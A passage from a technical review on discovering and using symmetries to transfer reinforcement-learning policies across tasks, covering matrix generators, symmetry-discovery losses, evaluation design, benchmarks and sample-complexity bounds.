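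The pattern captures what the policies have in common, such as a mirror symmetry within every task, and v captures the rest. Unlike the transfer rule, the pattern doesn't map one task to another. In the navigation example, the three entries don't restrict z to the unit circle, so the network would have learned to handle goals anywhere in the plane without learning that rotations relate the training goals.

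No published reinforcement-learning experiment seems to use a learned U. Work that combines symmetry with meta-reinforcement learning has mostly fixed the symmetry in advance. *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning* (*Introducing Symmetries*, 2021) replaces each weight of a network with a small recurrent network and gives all of these the same parameters. The designers choose this sharing rather than deriving it from the tasks.

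*Learning from Symmetry* (Yao, Bing and colleagues, 2022) cites Zhou and colleagues and describes such approaches as suitable only for simple tasks. Its own method uses a symmetry specified by hand. For example, after a simulated robot arm learns to close a drawer, the program reverses the arm's path, replaces the verb in the instruction with its opposite, and trains the agent on the resulting task of opening a drawer. Over five random seeds, the agent succeeded in 83% of attempts at held-out tasks, compared with 39% for the same learner without the generated tasks. Its success rate on the training tasks was slightly lower, at 93% compared with 99%. The generated tasks closely resemble the held-out ones, since both include opening a drawer, so the gain shows the value of a well-chosen symmetry but does not show that an agent could have found it.

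### Generators and the matrix exponential

Nitschke and Talebi learn maps between tasks, and they assume that these maps belong to a continuous group. A continuous group has infinitely many elements, but a few generators are enough to describe it. The link is the matrix exponential,

exp(M) = I + M + M²/2 + M³/6 + …

The generator of rotations in the plane is J = (0, −1; 1, 0). Since J² = −I, the series adds up to

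exp(θJ) = cos θ I + sin θ J,

which is the rotation by the angle θ in radians. A group with generators W₁ to W_d consists of the matrices exp(c₁W₁ + … + c_dW_d), so d coefficients identify an element. The matrix logarithm reverses the exponential and turns a rotation by θ back into θJ.

The exponential of a real matrix has a positive determinant, so this method can't represent reflections. It also can't represent slides unless it changes coordinates, because a slide moves the origin and multiplying by a matrix doesn't. Outside reinforcement learning, some methods can represent slides because they treat a generator as a rule that assigns a direction of motion to each point. For a slide, that direction is the same everywhere. *Learning Infinitesimal Generators of Continuous Symmetries from Data* (2024) trains a neural network to represent such a rule, and *Continuous Symmetry Discovery and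 Enforcement Using Infinitesimal Generators of Multi-parameter Group Actions* (2025) extends work that usually expresses the rule with polynomials.

### From recordings to a generator

The method starts from recorded states, actions, rewards and next states in each training task, one of which serves as the base task.

1. For each recorded pair (s, a), find the recorded pairs close to it, and keep those with nearly the same reward. The differences between these pairs and (s, a) point in directions along which the reward is constant. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a cloud of points spreads most, turns them into a basis. A neural network then smooths the bases over all pairs.
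2. For each other training task i, learn a matrix Aᵢ for states and a matrix Bᵢ for actions. They have to carry the constant-reward directions of the base task at (s, a) into constant-reward directions of task i at (Aᵢs, Bᵢa). The loss is the length of whatever part sticks out.
3. At the same time, require the transitions to match. If (s, a) leads to s′ in the base task, (Aᵢs, Bᵢa) should lead to Aᵢs′ in task i.
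4. Fit the generators so that the logarithms of all the Aᵢ are combinations of the state generators, and the logarithms of all the Bᵢ are combinations of the action generators. The training minimizes all these losses together.

The matrices map the base task to the new one, so Aᵢ is the inverse of the Lₕ in the transfer rule. Encoders and decoders can first change the coordinates of states and actions so that the group action becomes linear. In practice, the program learns the matrices' logarithms and computes the exponentials, which is easier than learning the matrices and computing their logarithms.

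In the navigation task, let the base goal be (1, 0) and the goal of task i be (0, 1). At (0, −0.5) in the base task, the reward is constant along (1, −2), the tangent of the circle around the goal. If Aᵢ is an anticlockwise quarter turn, it takes this point to (0.5, 0) and the direction to (2, 1), which is tangent to the circle around (0, 1), so the loss is zero. If Aᵢ were the identity, the point would stay at (0, −0.5) and the direction would stay (1, −2). The constant-reward direction of task i at that point is (1, 0), and the component of (1, −2) perpendicular to it has about 89% of the vector's length.

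Step 1 requires the reward to change noticeably between neighbours. Near the goal the reward is almost flat, so every neighbour passes the test and the directions become arbitrary. If the reward is zero except at the goal, this happens nearly everywhere. Neighbours also become scarce as the number of state variables grows, so the step would probably fail on camera images without a good encoder.

Step 4 needs more than one training task besides the base. With only one, the logarithm of its matrix is a perfect generator, so the step tests nothing. The position of the tasks matters too. Suppose the second task's goal is (−1, 0), directly opposite the base goal. The half turn that connects them is exp(πJ), but it is also exp(πM) with M = (0, −2; 0.5, 0), since J² = M² = −I. M moves points along ellipses, so halfway through the turn it would put the goal at (0, 0.5) instead of (0, 1). A third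 task elsewhere on the circle rules out M.

### What matching directions can miss

Nitschke and Talebi prove that the rewards can match only if the map carries constant-reward directions into constant-reward directions. This condition isn't sufficient, because the directions don't determine how high the reward is. For example, suppose the agent should stay away from the point z = (0, 1), and the reward is +‖s − z‖². The reward is constant on the same circles as before and the transitions are the same, so the quarter turn has zero loss, but the transferred policy would take the agent straight to the point it should avoid.

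Any rescaling of the reward passes the test in this way, but only some are harmful. If one task's rewards are three times the other's, the best policies are the same, so accepting the map is an advantage. An increasing but uneven rescaling can change the best policy. Without discounting, rewards of 2 and 2 have a higher total than rewards of 3 and 0, but after squaring, the totals are 8 and 9. Comparing the actual rewards at a few matched points would catch both this and the reversed sign. The problem doesn't arise in the navigation experiment, because all tasks use the same reward formula.

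The navigation reward depends only on the state, so the reward loss is the same for every action map Bᵢ, and only the transitions can determine Bᵢ. Matching them requires Aᵢ(s + a) = Aᵢs + Bᵢa, which forces Bᵢ = Aᵢ. Any invertible Aᵢ then satisfies the equation, so the transitions alone cannot determine Aᵢ. In the original coordinates, combining the two losses leaves the rotation as the only solution.

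It is unclear whether the experiment relied on this. Nitschke and Talebi write that their implementation considers only invariance, which they call sufficient for navigation. Invariance alone suits slides, which leave actions unchanged, better than rotations, which change them. The experiment may therefore not have tested the learning of Bᵢ.

### A faster test for symmetries

The constant-reward directions also help to find symmetries within a single task. If W generates a transformation of states and V the matching transformation of actions, the reward is invariant when

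R(exp(tW)s, exp(tV)a) = R(s, a) for all t.

A functional loss transforms recorded pairs (s, a) using random values of t and penalizes any change in reward. A differential loss uses only the start of the motion, where (s, a) moves in the direction (Ws, Va). The reward should be constant in that direction, so the loss penalizes any component of (Ws, Va) that lies outside the constant-reward directions.

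Nitschke and Talebi leave open whether the differential condition is sufficient. It is sufficient for the reward if it holds at every point, because the transformed pair then always moves in a direction in which the reward is constant as t grows, so the reward never changes along the path. *LieGG* (Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues, 2022) builds on a known theorem of this kind. Recorded data can test the condition only in the region they cover, and the path may leave that region.

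The functional loss takes its idea from Augerino, which Benton, Finzi and colleagues introduced in *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks* (2020). Augerino starts with six known generators for images, such as rotation, shifts and scaling, and learns how far to apply each one. It trains a network on randomly transformed images and adds a small bonus for wider ranges, so each range grows until it starts to hurt the predictions. On pictures of game characters whose labels stay the same for rotations of up to 45 degrees, Augerino learned approximately that range. Nitschke and Talebi keep the random sampling but learn the generator matrices instead of the ranges.

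The differential loss converged after about 2,500 steps on the navigation task, in ten runs from identical starting points. The functional loss took about 25,000 steps and varied more between runs. It reached a slightly lower final value, but training with either loss recovered the rotations.

This comparison doesn't cover the whole method. Rotation about the goal is a symmetry within one task, and it is a matrix only in coordinates centred on the goal. Both losses are also zero if W and V are zero, so training has to keep the generators away from zero somehow. The step count leaves out finding neighbours and fitting the directions. The functional loss, however, needs rewards at transformed points that the agent may never have visited, so in practice it needs a learned reward model.

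The differential condition is linear in the entries of W, so gradient descent may not be necessary at all. Moskalev and colleagues use this to extract symmetries from a trained network. Each data point gives one linear equation for the generator, and a singular value decomposition, a standard matrix computation, finds all the solutions together. In coordinates centred on the goal, the equation for a state x is

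x₁(w₁₁x₁ + w₁₂x₂) + x₂(w₂₁x₁ + w₂₂x₂) = 0.

The point (1, 0) gives w₁₁ = 0, and the point (0, 1) gives w₂₂ = 0. The point (1, 1) then gives w₁₂ = −w₂₁, so three points are enough to show that W is a multiple of J.

The same calculation also gives the number of generators, which Nitschke and Talebi's method has to assume. With the reward alone, there are five independent solutions for the pair (W, V), four of which change only the actions. Requiring the transitions to match as well forces V = W and leaves one solution. An agent would still need accurate gradients of the reward, which Moskalev and colleagues take from a trained network. In their experiments, the network's invariance became more exact with more training data.

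### Transfer to unseen goals

For the transfer experiment, Nitschke and Talebi drew four training goals at random from the unit circle. They compared their agent with CCM, which Fu, Tang and colleagues introduced in *Towards Effective Context for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2020). CCM's policy relies on a contrastively learned task embedding. They measured regret, the value of the best policy minus that of the agent's policy.

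CCM's regret rose steadily with the distance between the test goal and the nearest training goal, while the agent with the learned symmetry kept its regret low around the whole circle. The largest gap between four random points on a circle averages about 188 degrees, so the hardest goals were typically some 90 degrees from the nearest training goal. That distance is a severe test for a method that relies on smoothness, but the tasks form exactly one orbit, which makes them easy for a method that relies on rotations.

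Nitschke and Talebi did not count exploration toward the regret. They first gave the agents enough free episodes to estimate the task reliably, because they wanted to study generalization separately. Fu and colleagues, however, consider exploration central to the problem. They point out that tasks with different goals look alike in most places, and they train a separate exploration policy with a bonus for steps that make the task easier to identify.

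### Finding a new task's place in the family

In a new task, Nitschke and Talebi's agent collects data with a random policy and estimates the constant-reward directions and the transitions. It keeps the generators fixed and searches only for the coefficients c₁ to c_d that minimize the losses from steps 2 and 3. In navigation, the only coefficient is an angle.

Without a group, the agent would have to fit complete maps between tasks. Even in the plane, two unrestricted matrices have eight entries to fit, while a rotation has one angle. *Learning Action Translator for Meta Reinforcement Learning on Sparse-Reward Tasks* (2022) learns a state translator and an action translator together to transfer a robot arm's reaching policy to a different goal, but a further goal would need new translators. *Learning to Undo* (2026) studies tasks that are identical except for how the agent observes the states,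 and aims to learn the map between the two kinds of observation from as little data in the new task as possible.

An agent that knows the group and the base task's reward function could find the angle from very little data. Suppose the unknown goal is (0, 1).

1. At the origin the reward is −1. Every goal on the circle gives this reward, so the agent learns nothing.
2. At (0.5, 0) the reward is −1.25. Only the goals (0, 1) and (0, −1) fit.
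3. At (0, 0.5) the reward is −0.25, while the goal (0, −1) would have given −2.25. Only (0, 1) is left.

The rewards predicted for two candidate goals z and z′ on the circle differ by 2 s·(z − z′). This difference is zero at the origin and grows as the agent moves away from it. A random policy that stays near the start is therefore a poor way to collect data if the rewards are noisy.

### When the data fit several group elements

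Sometimes no amount of data can single out one group element, but this can be harmless. If goals lie on a sphere in three dimensions, the rotations have three generators, but two numbers are enough to locate a goal. Rotating the sphere about the axis through the goal leaves the task unchanged, so a curve of coefficients fits the data equally well. All of them satisfy the reward and transition equations everywhere, so any of them transfers an optimal policy, and the agent only needs to identify the task.

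The ambiguity is harmful when two elements fit every situation the agent has visited but lead to different policies. Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar (2020) analyse a related problem in *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration*, where they call a state-action pair identifying for two tasks if its reward or transition probabilities differ between them. Similarly, when the group is known, an agent can tell two elements h and h′ apart only by visiting state-action pairs whose rewards or transitions differ under h and h′.

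With sparse rewards such pairs are rare. Suppose the navigation reward is 1 within a distance of 0.1 from the goal and 0 elsewhere. An agent that knows the rotations exactly doesn't have to learn how to reach the goal, but it may still have to check about 32 places around the circle to find it. Dorfman and colleagues trained an agent on a similar task, with goals on a semicircle. In the first episode it swept along the semicircle until it found the reward, and in the second it went there directly. An agent that guesses one goal per episode and walks to it, a common strategy, needs more episodes.

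The training data can be ambiguous in the same way. In the example of the two corridors with one reward each, if each recording comes from an agent that has already learned its task, one shows only steps from the middle to the right end and the other only steps from the middle to the left end. The reflection fits these recordings perfectly, but so does a single corridor with a reward at both ends, which requires no map between tasks. A learner that assumes a single corridor would consider both directions equally good from the middle, and it would be wrong half the time.

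Dorfman and colleagues prove that the ambiguity disappears if, for every two tasks, the recordings of both include an identifying pair. They achieve this by also running the policy learned in each task in the other tasks. If the tasks differ only in their rewards and the reward functions are known, copying recordings from one task to another and recomputing the rewards is enough. In their experiments, agents trained without these additions did poorly when each recording covered only its own task's identifying pairs. In the corridor example, recording one walk to the left end of the corridor with its reward on the right would remove the ambiguity.

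## How is transfer through a learned symmetry tested?

An experiment can test whether a learned transformation is correct, whether it helps on the training tasks, or whether it carries a policy or a model to unseen tasks. Success on one of these doesn't guarantee success on another. Liu and colleagues checked whether MIRROR's maps were correct and used them to improve policies on the tasks they were learned from, but did not try them on a new task. A map can also transfer a policy successfully and still suggest the wrong family. In the navigation task, the slide from one goal to another transfers the policy perfectly, but repeating it leads away from the circle of goals.

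### Is the transformation correct?

If the experimenter knows the true generator J, the learned generator W can be compared with it directly. Doubling a generator doesn't change the group, so the comparison should ignore size:

distance(W, J) = 1 − |⟨W, J⟩| ÷ (‖W‖ ‖J‖)

Here ⟨W, J⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖W‖ is the square root of ⟨W, W⟩. The generator that Yang and colleagues found for the chemical reaction is at a distance of about 0.00015 from the rotation generator. The generator (0, −2; 0.5, 0), which moves points along ellipses, is at a distance of 0.14.

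This measure only makes sense in fixed coordinates. An encoder produces its own coordinates, and the ellipses become circles if those coordinates are suitably stretched. The eigenvalues of a generator don't depend on the coordinates, so they are a fairer comparison when an encoder is used.

Without a known generator, a simulator still allows a direct test, because it can start from any state. For a map from a new task to the base task, the equivariance error is the average of

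‖T₀(Lₕs, Kₕa) − Lₕ T(s, a)‖² + (R₀(Lₕs, Kₕa) − R(s, a))²

where T gives the next state in the new task, and T₀ and R₀ belong to the base task. It is zero at every state and action exactly when the two conditions of the transfer rule hold.

Liu and colleagues had to judge transformations of camera images, so they compared whole sets of recordings. Their measure is the Wasserstein distance, the cost of the cheapest way to match the transformed recordings to the original ones. The cost of matching two recordings is

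‖f(o₁) − f(o₂)‖² + ‖a₁ − a₂‖² + ‖f(o₁′) − f(o₂′)‖² + ‖r₁ − r₂‖²

where f is a pretrained network that turns an image into a list of features. They averaged the distance over 256 angles. A map that leaves everything unchanged gets a perfect score, so an experiment should also report how far the map moves the images and commands.

Nitschke and Talebi also measured the loss of an oracle that uses the true symmetry. This is a useful comparison because even the oracle may not reach zero loss when it has to estimate the rewards' directions from data.

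### Does it help in a new task?

On the training tasks, the natural measure is the gain in success rate or return from using the symmetry, with the same amount of data. For new tasks, return alone can mislead because some tasks offer more reward than others. Regret corrects for this:

regret(π; z) = V*(s₀; z) − V^π(s₀; z)

where s₀ is the starting state and V^π is the value of the agent's policy. V* is only easy to compute in simple tasks. Elsewhere, the experimenter can substitute the score of an agent that trained on the test task for a long time.

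Average regret doesn't reveal whether the agent only copes with tasks close to its training tasks. Nitschke and Talebi therefore plot regret against the distance to the nearest training task,

δ(z) = smallest d(z, zᵢ) over all training tasks zᵢ.

In the navigation task with γ = 0.9, an agent that starts at the origin and goes to a training goal at an angle δ from the test goal has a regret of 9 × (2 − 2 cos δ), which is 2.4 at 30 degrees and 18 at 90 degrees. An agent that knows the rotations but always misjudges the angle by 5 degrees has a regret of 0.07, however far the test goal is from the training goals. Regret that stays flat as this distance grows therefore indicates a learned symmetry, while rising regret suggests reliance on smoothness.

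Measured transfer also depends on how many trials the agent gets in the new task. Let S(k) be the average success rate over the test tasks after k trials in each, so that S(0) measures zero-shot transfer. Papers use "zero-shot" in different ways. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) allows an agent to adapt within its one test episode but not to train on the test tasks. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) excludes most agents that learn from their recent history, because they usually need many episodes. Liu and colleagues use "zero-shot" to mean moving a policy from simulation to a real arm, with the task unchanged. Nitschke and Talebi's agent explores the new task before the measurement starts, so its results correspond to S(k) for some k above zero.

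A fair account of the data includes everything the agent used:

total = data for discovery + data for solving the base task + data from the new tasks

The steps that Nitschke and Talebi report for their two losses appear to be training updates on existing recordings, so they can't be used in this sum.

### Training tasks and test tasks

Kirk and colleagues describe a family of tasks as a contextual MDP. A variable called the context, which plays the role of z, determines the task and stays fixed during an episode. The experimenter chooses a set of training contexts and a set of test contexts, and the agent should maximize its average return on the test set. Many papers also report the generalization gap,

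gap(π) = average return on the training set − average return on the test set.

The gap between training and test return can be misleading, because a random policy has a gap near zero and the test tasks may be easier than the training tasks. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend test return as the main measure and the gap as a supplement.

Kirk and colleagues classify test contexts by their position relative to the training contexts. Suppose an agent trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity is 1, and with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction is 1. A friction of 0.7 with a gravity of 1 is interpolation. Setting both to 0.5 is combinatorial interpolation, because the agent has seen each value but never the two together. A friction of 0.2 is extrapolation, and they see no reason to expect standard methods to work there without prior knowledge.

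A symmetry is a form of prior knowledge, but whether it applies to a new task doesn't depend on how far that task is from the training tasks. If the symmetry is rotation and the training goals lie between 0 and 90 degrees on a circle, a goal at 200 degrees is a large extrapolation, but it is on the same orbit, so a rotation can map a training goal to it. A goal just outside the circle is a small extrapolation, but no rotation reaches it. Experiments on symmetry should therefore separately test tasks within the training range, tasks outside that range but on the same orbit, and tasks off the orbit.

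Test tasks on the training tasks' orbit show whether the agent can use the group at all. The agent should also be tested on tasks off the orbit, to see whether it can detect that no group element fits. Its regret on those tasks should be no higher than that of an agent without the symmetry.

In the remaining kind of task, the experimenter breaks the symmetry on purpose and controls by how much. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* measures the breaking at each state-action pair by comparing the task with its average over the group:

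ε_R(s, a) = |R(s, a) − average of R(h·s, h·a) over all h|

ε_P(s, a) = ½ Σ |P(s, a, s′) − average of P(h·s, h·a, h·s′) over all h|, with the sum over all s′

In the corridor with a reward only at the right end, ε_R under the reflection is 0.5 for the two steps that enter an end cell and 0 for all other steps, and ε_P is 0 everywhere. The paper's grid world adds obstacles to break the symmetry further.

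Combinatorial interpolation can make the test on the orbit much stronger. Suppose an agent practises opening a light drawer at many angles and a heavy drawer at only one. If it can then open the heavy drawer at other angles, it has found the rotations on one orbit and applied them to another. Memorizing solutions for the light drawer would not be enough. None of the experiments on discovered symmetries described so far uses this design.

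### A test set that favours its own group

In this invented example, two agents train on the navigation task with goals at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The Turner assumes that all tasks are quarter turns of one another, so it only considers the goals (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The Slider assumes that tasks differ by repeated slides, so it considers (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 2), (2, −1) and so on. Both assumptions fit the training tasks exactly. In a new task, each agent goes to its candidate goal nearest the true goal. The table shows the reward each agent loses per step as a result.

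| Test goals | Turner | Slider |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) and (0, −1), made by quarter turns | 0 | 2 |
| (−1, 2) and (2, −1), made by slides | 2 | 0 |

If an experimenter assumes that tasks are related by rotation and generates test tasks by rotating the training tasks, an agent that makes the same assumption will appear to generalize perfectly. But the agent has discovered nothing, and it would get the same score wherever the real goals were. The experimenter should instead take test tasks from a source that doesn't depend on the assumed symmetry group, such as the real positions of the objects a robot has to handle, and choose them before looking at what the agent has learned.

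### Benchmarks with controlled variation

Many benchmarks don't allow such choices. Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues list, 21 generate some or all of their variety from a random seed. An experimenter who controls only the seed can't request a task on a particular orbit.

Two benchmarks from 2026 give more control. Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, train world models, which predict the next state from the current state and action, in one 13-by-13 room of a grid. They then freeze the models and measure their errors elsewhere. Some test rooms are copies of the training room moved by 26 or 39 cells, so they lie on its orbit under slides. Others have new obstacles in the old place, or both changes together. The measure is

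log₁₀(prediction error in the test room ÷ average error in the training room),

so a value of 1 means ten times the error.

Models that received the agent's global position got worse as the room moved farther away, while models that instead received the distances to the nearest obstacles or walls stayed much more stable. These distances don't change when the whole room moves, so this input has the symmetry built in, and Mesbah and Wu treat it as an optimistic reference. The rooms with new obstacles are a less clean test, because an agent that receives only its position has no information about where the new obstacles are.

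*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (Benad, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Actuator Inversion Benchmark. In many of its tasks, one hidden variable reverses the effect of the agent's actions or swaps two of them, and another changes a quantity such as the length of a pole. There are 20 training contexts, 20 new contexts from the same range and 20 from outside it.

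The benchmark suits symmetry methods, although the study doesn't include one. If the reward treats an action and its opposite alike, negating the actions and leaving the states unchanged maps a reversed task onto the normal task with the same pole. Nitschke and Talebi's generators could represent this map for two actions, since negating both is a half turn. They could not represent it for a single action, or a swap of two actions, because both are reflections. Both directions presumably occur in training, though, so the benchmark tests whether an agent recognizes a reversal, not whether it can predict one that was absent from training.

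### Which comparisons are necessary?

An agent may score high on a new task for reasons other than a learned symmetry, and it may score low even if the symmetry is useful. Each of the following comparisons rules out one alternative explanation.

| Comparison | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Known symmetry built in | A low score means the symmetry is useless, not that the agent learned it badly |
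| Data augmentation | More varied training data would have been enough |
| Context-based meta-learning | Smoothness between tasks would have been enough |
| Training on more tasks | The data spent on discovery would have helped as much as extra practice |
| Untransformed base policy | The new tasks are so similar that they need no transformation |

The built-in symmetry sets an upper limit on performance only if it is correct. For example, MIRROR outperformed a method that rotated the picture, but rotation was the wrong transformation because the camera was slanted.

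Chapman and colleagues augment data by linear extrapolation, without using a group, which makes their method a useful baseline on tasks near the training tasks.

The results of Benad and colleagues illustrate why a single policy trained on many tasks is a useful baseline. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.71 on tasks that one policy can handle, the same as an agent that was told the context. On tasks that conflict, for example because actions are reversed or swapped, it scored 0.41, while the informed agent scored 0.74. Only conflicting tasks can show that an agent benefits from knowing how tasks differ. An agent with memory, which had to infer the context, scored 0.73 on them, so a symmetry method should also be compared with such an agent.

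### How the main studies were designed

The studies in the table differ in what they learned and what they left unseen. One of them, *Learning Abstract World Models with a Group-Structured Latent Space* (Delliaux, François-Lavet and colleagues, 2025), builds a known group into a world model. The group describes the agent's own moves. For example, seven steps around a ring of seven cells lead back to the start.

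| Study | Group | Training tasks | What was unseen | Compared with | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitschke and Talebi | discovered | 4 | other goals on the same circle | context-based meta-learning | 2-D navigation |
| Liu and colleagues | named, effect learned | 1 for each map | no new task | no symmetry, hand-specified symmetry, two discovery methods | robot arm |
| Zhou and colleagues | discovered as a weight pattern | 400 to 8,000 in the artificial problems | new filters and image classes | meta-learning, convolution | supervised learning |
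| Kim and colleagues | none, map learned | several | new goals, pushing, tracing | other learned maps | pairs of robots |
| Huang and colleagues | named | 1 | tilted holes | vertical hole, corrected simulation | part insertion |
| Delliaux and colleagues | named | 1 | transitions within the same task | world model without a group | grids, 3-D game |
| *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* | named | 1 | no new task | ordinary, strictly equivariant and approximately equivariant agents | grid, simulated robots |

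Only Nitschke and Talebi discovered a group and then used it in unseen decision tasks. Their transfer experiment includes only one of the five comparisons above, context-based meta-learning, and all of its test goals lie on the training goals' orbit. Their result also depends on which four training goals they drew. Pairs of opposite or nearly opposite goals, for instance, would have made the ellipses hard to rule out. Repeating the whole experiment with newly drawn training goals would show how often discovery succeeds, which repeated runs on the same four goals can't show.

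## How much data does a shared symmetry save, and when is it worth discovering?

An agent that knows a symmetry can learn about a whole orbit from one trial, so the data it saves depends on the number of orbits. The theory of this saving is fairly complete for small tasks, but it assumes that the agent knows the symmetry from the start. Whether a symmetry is worth discovering also depends on the resources discovery requires and on how well simpler methods perform.

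### Counting orbits

Suppose an agent moves up, down, left or right on a 100-by-100 grid with a reward in each corner. With 10,000 states and four actions, a table of Q-values has 40,000 entries. The four quarter turns group the state-action pairs into 10,000 orbits of four pairs each.

The division is exact because the group acts freely, meaning that every element except the identity changes every state-action pair. On a 101-by-101 grid, turns leave the centre cell in place but change the direction of its four moves, so the group still acts freely on the pairs. If the agent could also stand still, the centre cell paired with that action would form an orbit of its own.

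*Reinforcement Learning Using known Invariances* proves what the smaller number is worth for Q-learning with a table. The agent adds a bonus to the values of pairs it has rarely tried, and after every step it updates the whole orbit of the pair it has just tried. Let H be the length of an episode and T the total number of steps. With high probability, the regret summed over all episodes is at most a constant times

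√(H⁴ × number of orbits × T × ι),

where ι grows only logarithmically with the number of pairs and steps. The known bound for ordinary Q-learning has the number of pairs in place of the number of orbits. On the grid, the square root of 40,000 is 200 and the square root of 10,000 is 100, so the bound halves. The saving in data is larger than that. Average regret per step shrinks with the square root of T, so the agent reaches any given average after a quarter of the steps.

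The same count applies to transfer. Suppose there are four grid tasks, each with a reward in a different corner, and the agent can see which task it is in. Merged into one larger task, they have 160,000 pairs, but the quarter turns group these into 40,000 orbits. The bound on the data needed to learn all four tasks is therefore no larger than the bound for one.

### What the theorems cover

Tables are impractical for large tasks, so *Reinforcement Learning Using known Invariances* also analyses a method based on kernels, functions that measure how similar two state-action pairs are. Averaging a kernel over the group makes it treat all members of an orbit alike:

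k_G(x, y) = (1 / size of the group) × Σ k(h·x, y), with the sum over all h

The regret bound for this method shrinks in proportion to the size of the group, while the Q-learning bound shrinks with its square root, but this method's bound is looser to begin with. For a table, it grows with the number of state-action pairs instead of the square root of that number, so on the grid the relevant factor falls from 40,000 to 10,000, compared with 200 to 100 for Q-learning. For a common family of kernels with smoothness ν in d dimensions, the bound grows faster than the number of episodes unless 2ν exceeds d(d + 1). Regret can't grow that fast, so with many dimensions the bound eventually becomes too large to be informative.

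The experiments are more encouraging. In one, an agent crosses a frozen grid with four holes, and every episode has a new random layout. An agent with the eight symmetries of the square built into its kernel had lower regret over 2,000 episodes than one with an ordinary kernel, and it scored higher on 40 test layouts, averaged over 20 random seeds. Neither agent had finished learning by then. The method also becomes slow after a few thousand samples.

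*Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* bounds the number of episodes in which an agent's policy falls short of the optimum by more than ε. The ordinary upper bound is proportional to H² × C × (number of state-action pairs) ÷ ε², where H is the episode length and C is the largest number of possible next states. The paper divides this bound by the product of the orbit sizes of states, actions and next states.

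This formula counts the same group more than once. On the grid, states and actions both have orbits of size four, so the formula divides the 40,000 pairs by 16 and gets 2,500. That is only one pair for each merged cell, so the agent would have no choice of action. The right divisor is four, because each rotation acts on the state and the action together. The paper's result for a ring of cells avoids this problem because rotating the ring doesn't change the actions, so the saving equals the size of the group.

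The paper also gives a lower bound on the data needed, which, counted correctly, is proportional to H² × (number of orbits) ÷ ε². In the worst case, even an agent that knows the symmetry therefore needs data for every orbit. The version for continuous tasks requires smooth rewards and transitions and a group that acts freely on states and on actions. Rotations fail this condition whenever the agent can stand still, because no rotation changes a displacement of zero.

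In the ring experiment, an agent had to reach a goal among mines. One version of the agent always saw the ring rotated so that the goal came first. The table shows the average number of steps each version needed, over ten seeds.

| Cells | Ordinary agent | Agent with symmetry | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 281 | 290 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 1,444 | 617 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 3,016 | 997 | 3.0 |
| 40 | 177,334 | 2,157 | 82 |

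In theory, the ratio should equal the number of cells, but it is far lower for small rings, probably because a neural network generalizes somewhat between positions on its own. With 40 cells, the ordinary agent almost failed to learn. The bounds give the correct direction of the effect, but they can't be used to predict the size of the saving in a particular task.

### Using a symmetry that is already known

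A designer who knows the group can use it in several ways. The Q-learning method above is a form of data augmentation, and with a table it works as well as building the symmetry in. With neural networks the two differ, because augmentation trains the network to behave symmetrically but doesn't guarantee that it will. *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* compares two methods that enforce the symmetry exactly, using Rubik's cubes, which have 24 rotations. One is an equivariant network. The other rotates each cube to a standard pose, whichever of its 24 versions comes first in a fixed order, and gives that to an ordinary network. On 4-by-4 cubes, the ordinary network alone solved 62%, the ordinary network with the standard pose solved 97%, and the equivariant network solved 95%. On 5-by-5 cubes the rates were 43%, 84% and 81%. On 2-by-2 and 3-by-3 cubes all three solved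 nearly everything.

Using a standard pose is another form of the transfer rule, which transforms the state, chooses an action there, and maps the action back. Camera images have no fixed order to pick a pose from, so *Eq.Bot* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network to choose among four rotations of the image. The robot's policy runs once on the rotated image, and the program rotates its action back. If turning the scene by 90 degrees always changes the chosen rotation by 90 degrees, the policy always receives the same image and the combined system is exactly equivariant. A scene that looks the same after a half turn breaks this condition, because two rotations tie.

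Deng and colleagues tested this with robots that learn from demonstrations rather than rewards. The table shows scores for straightening a rope with CLIPORT, a policy that follows instructions to pick and place objects.

| Demonstrations | CLIPORT | With standard pose |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48.6 | 64.9 |
| 100 | 62.4 | 93.6 |
| 1,000 | 90.6 | 96.2 |

The gain is largest at 100 demonstrations and small at 1,000, when the ordinary policy performs nearly as well. On a real arm, the average success rate of a large pretrained policy rose from 63% (19 of 30 attempts) to 83% (25 of 30), but the sample is small. The extra computation for the more accurate of the two pose networks more than doubled CLIPORT's response time, while the other network added 11%. Rotations finer than 90 degrees did not consistently improve results, perhaps because they blur the image.

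A softer option is to add the symmetry to the training objective. Zhen and colleagues did this with mirror reflections in six simulated control tasks, using PPO and soft actor-critic with five seeds. In the three walking tasks, PPO with the reflection matched the final score of ordinary PPO after 41% to 63% of the steps. This is close to what the theory suggests, since a group of two elements halves the number of orbits. Soft actor-critic with the reflection needed only 11% to 44% of the steps, but it also used a higher learning rate and larger batches. Ordinary soft actor-critic was unstable with these settings, so the reflection may have helped mainly by making faster training possible.

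PPO did best with a penalty weight of 0.1, and with 0.25 or 0.5 it learned worse and less steadily. Zhen and colleagues also tried augmentation that used no symmetry, adding random noise to the states or rescaling them, and this often made PPO worse than no augmentation. Transformed data help if the task really has the symmetry used to transform them. A hand-specified symmetry can do worse than none, as rotating the pictures did in the MIRROR experiments.

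### Does built-in symmetry still help at scale?

Richard Sutton argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that methods that rely on computing power eventually beat those with built-in human knowledge. On this view, a large ordinary network with enough data will learn the symmetry by itself. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) presents the evidence for this view, then argues against it. Brehmer and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary networks with data augmentation can match equivariant ones given enough computing power, and AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, does well without an equivariant network.

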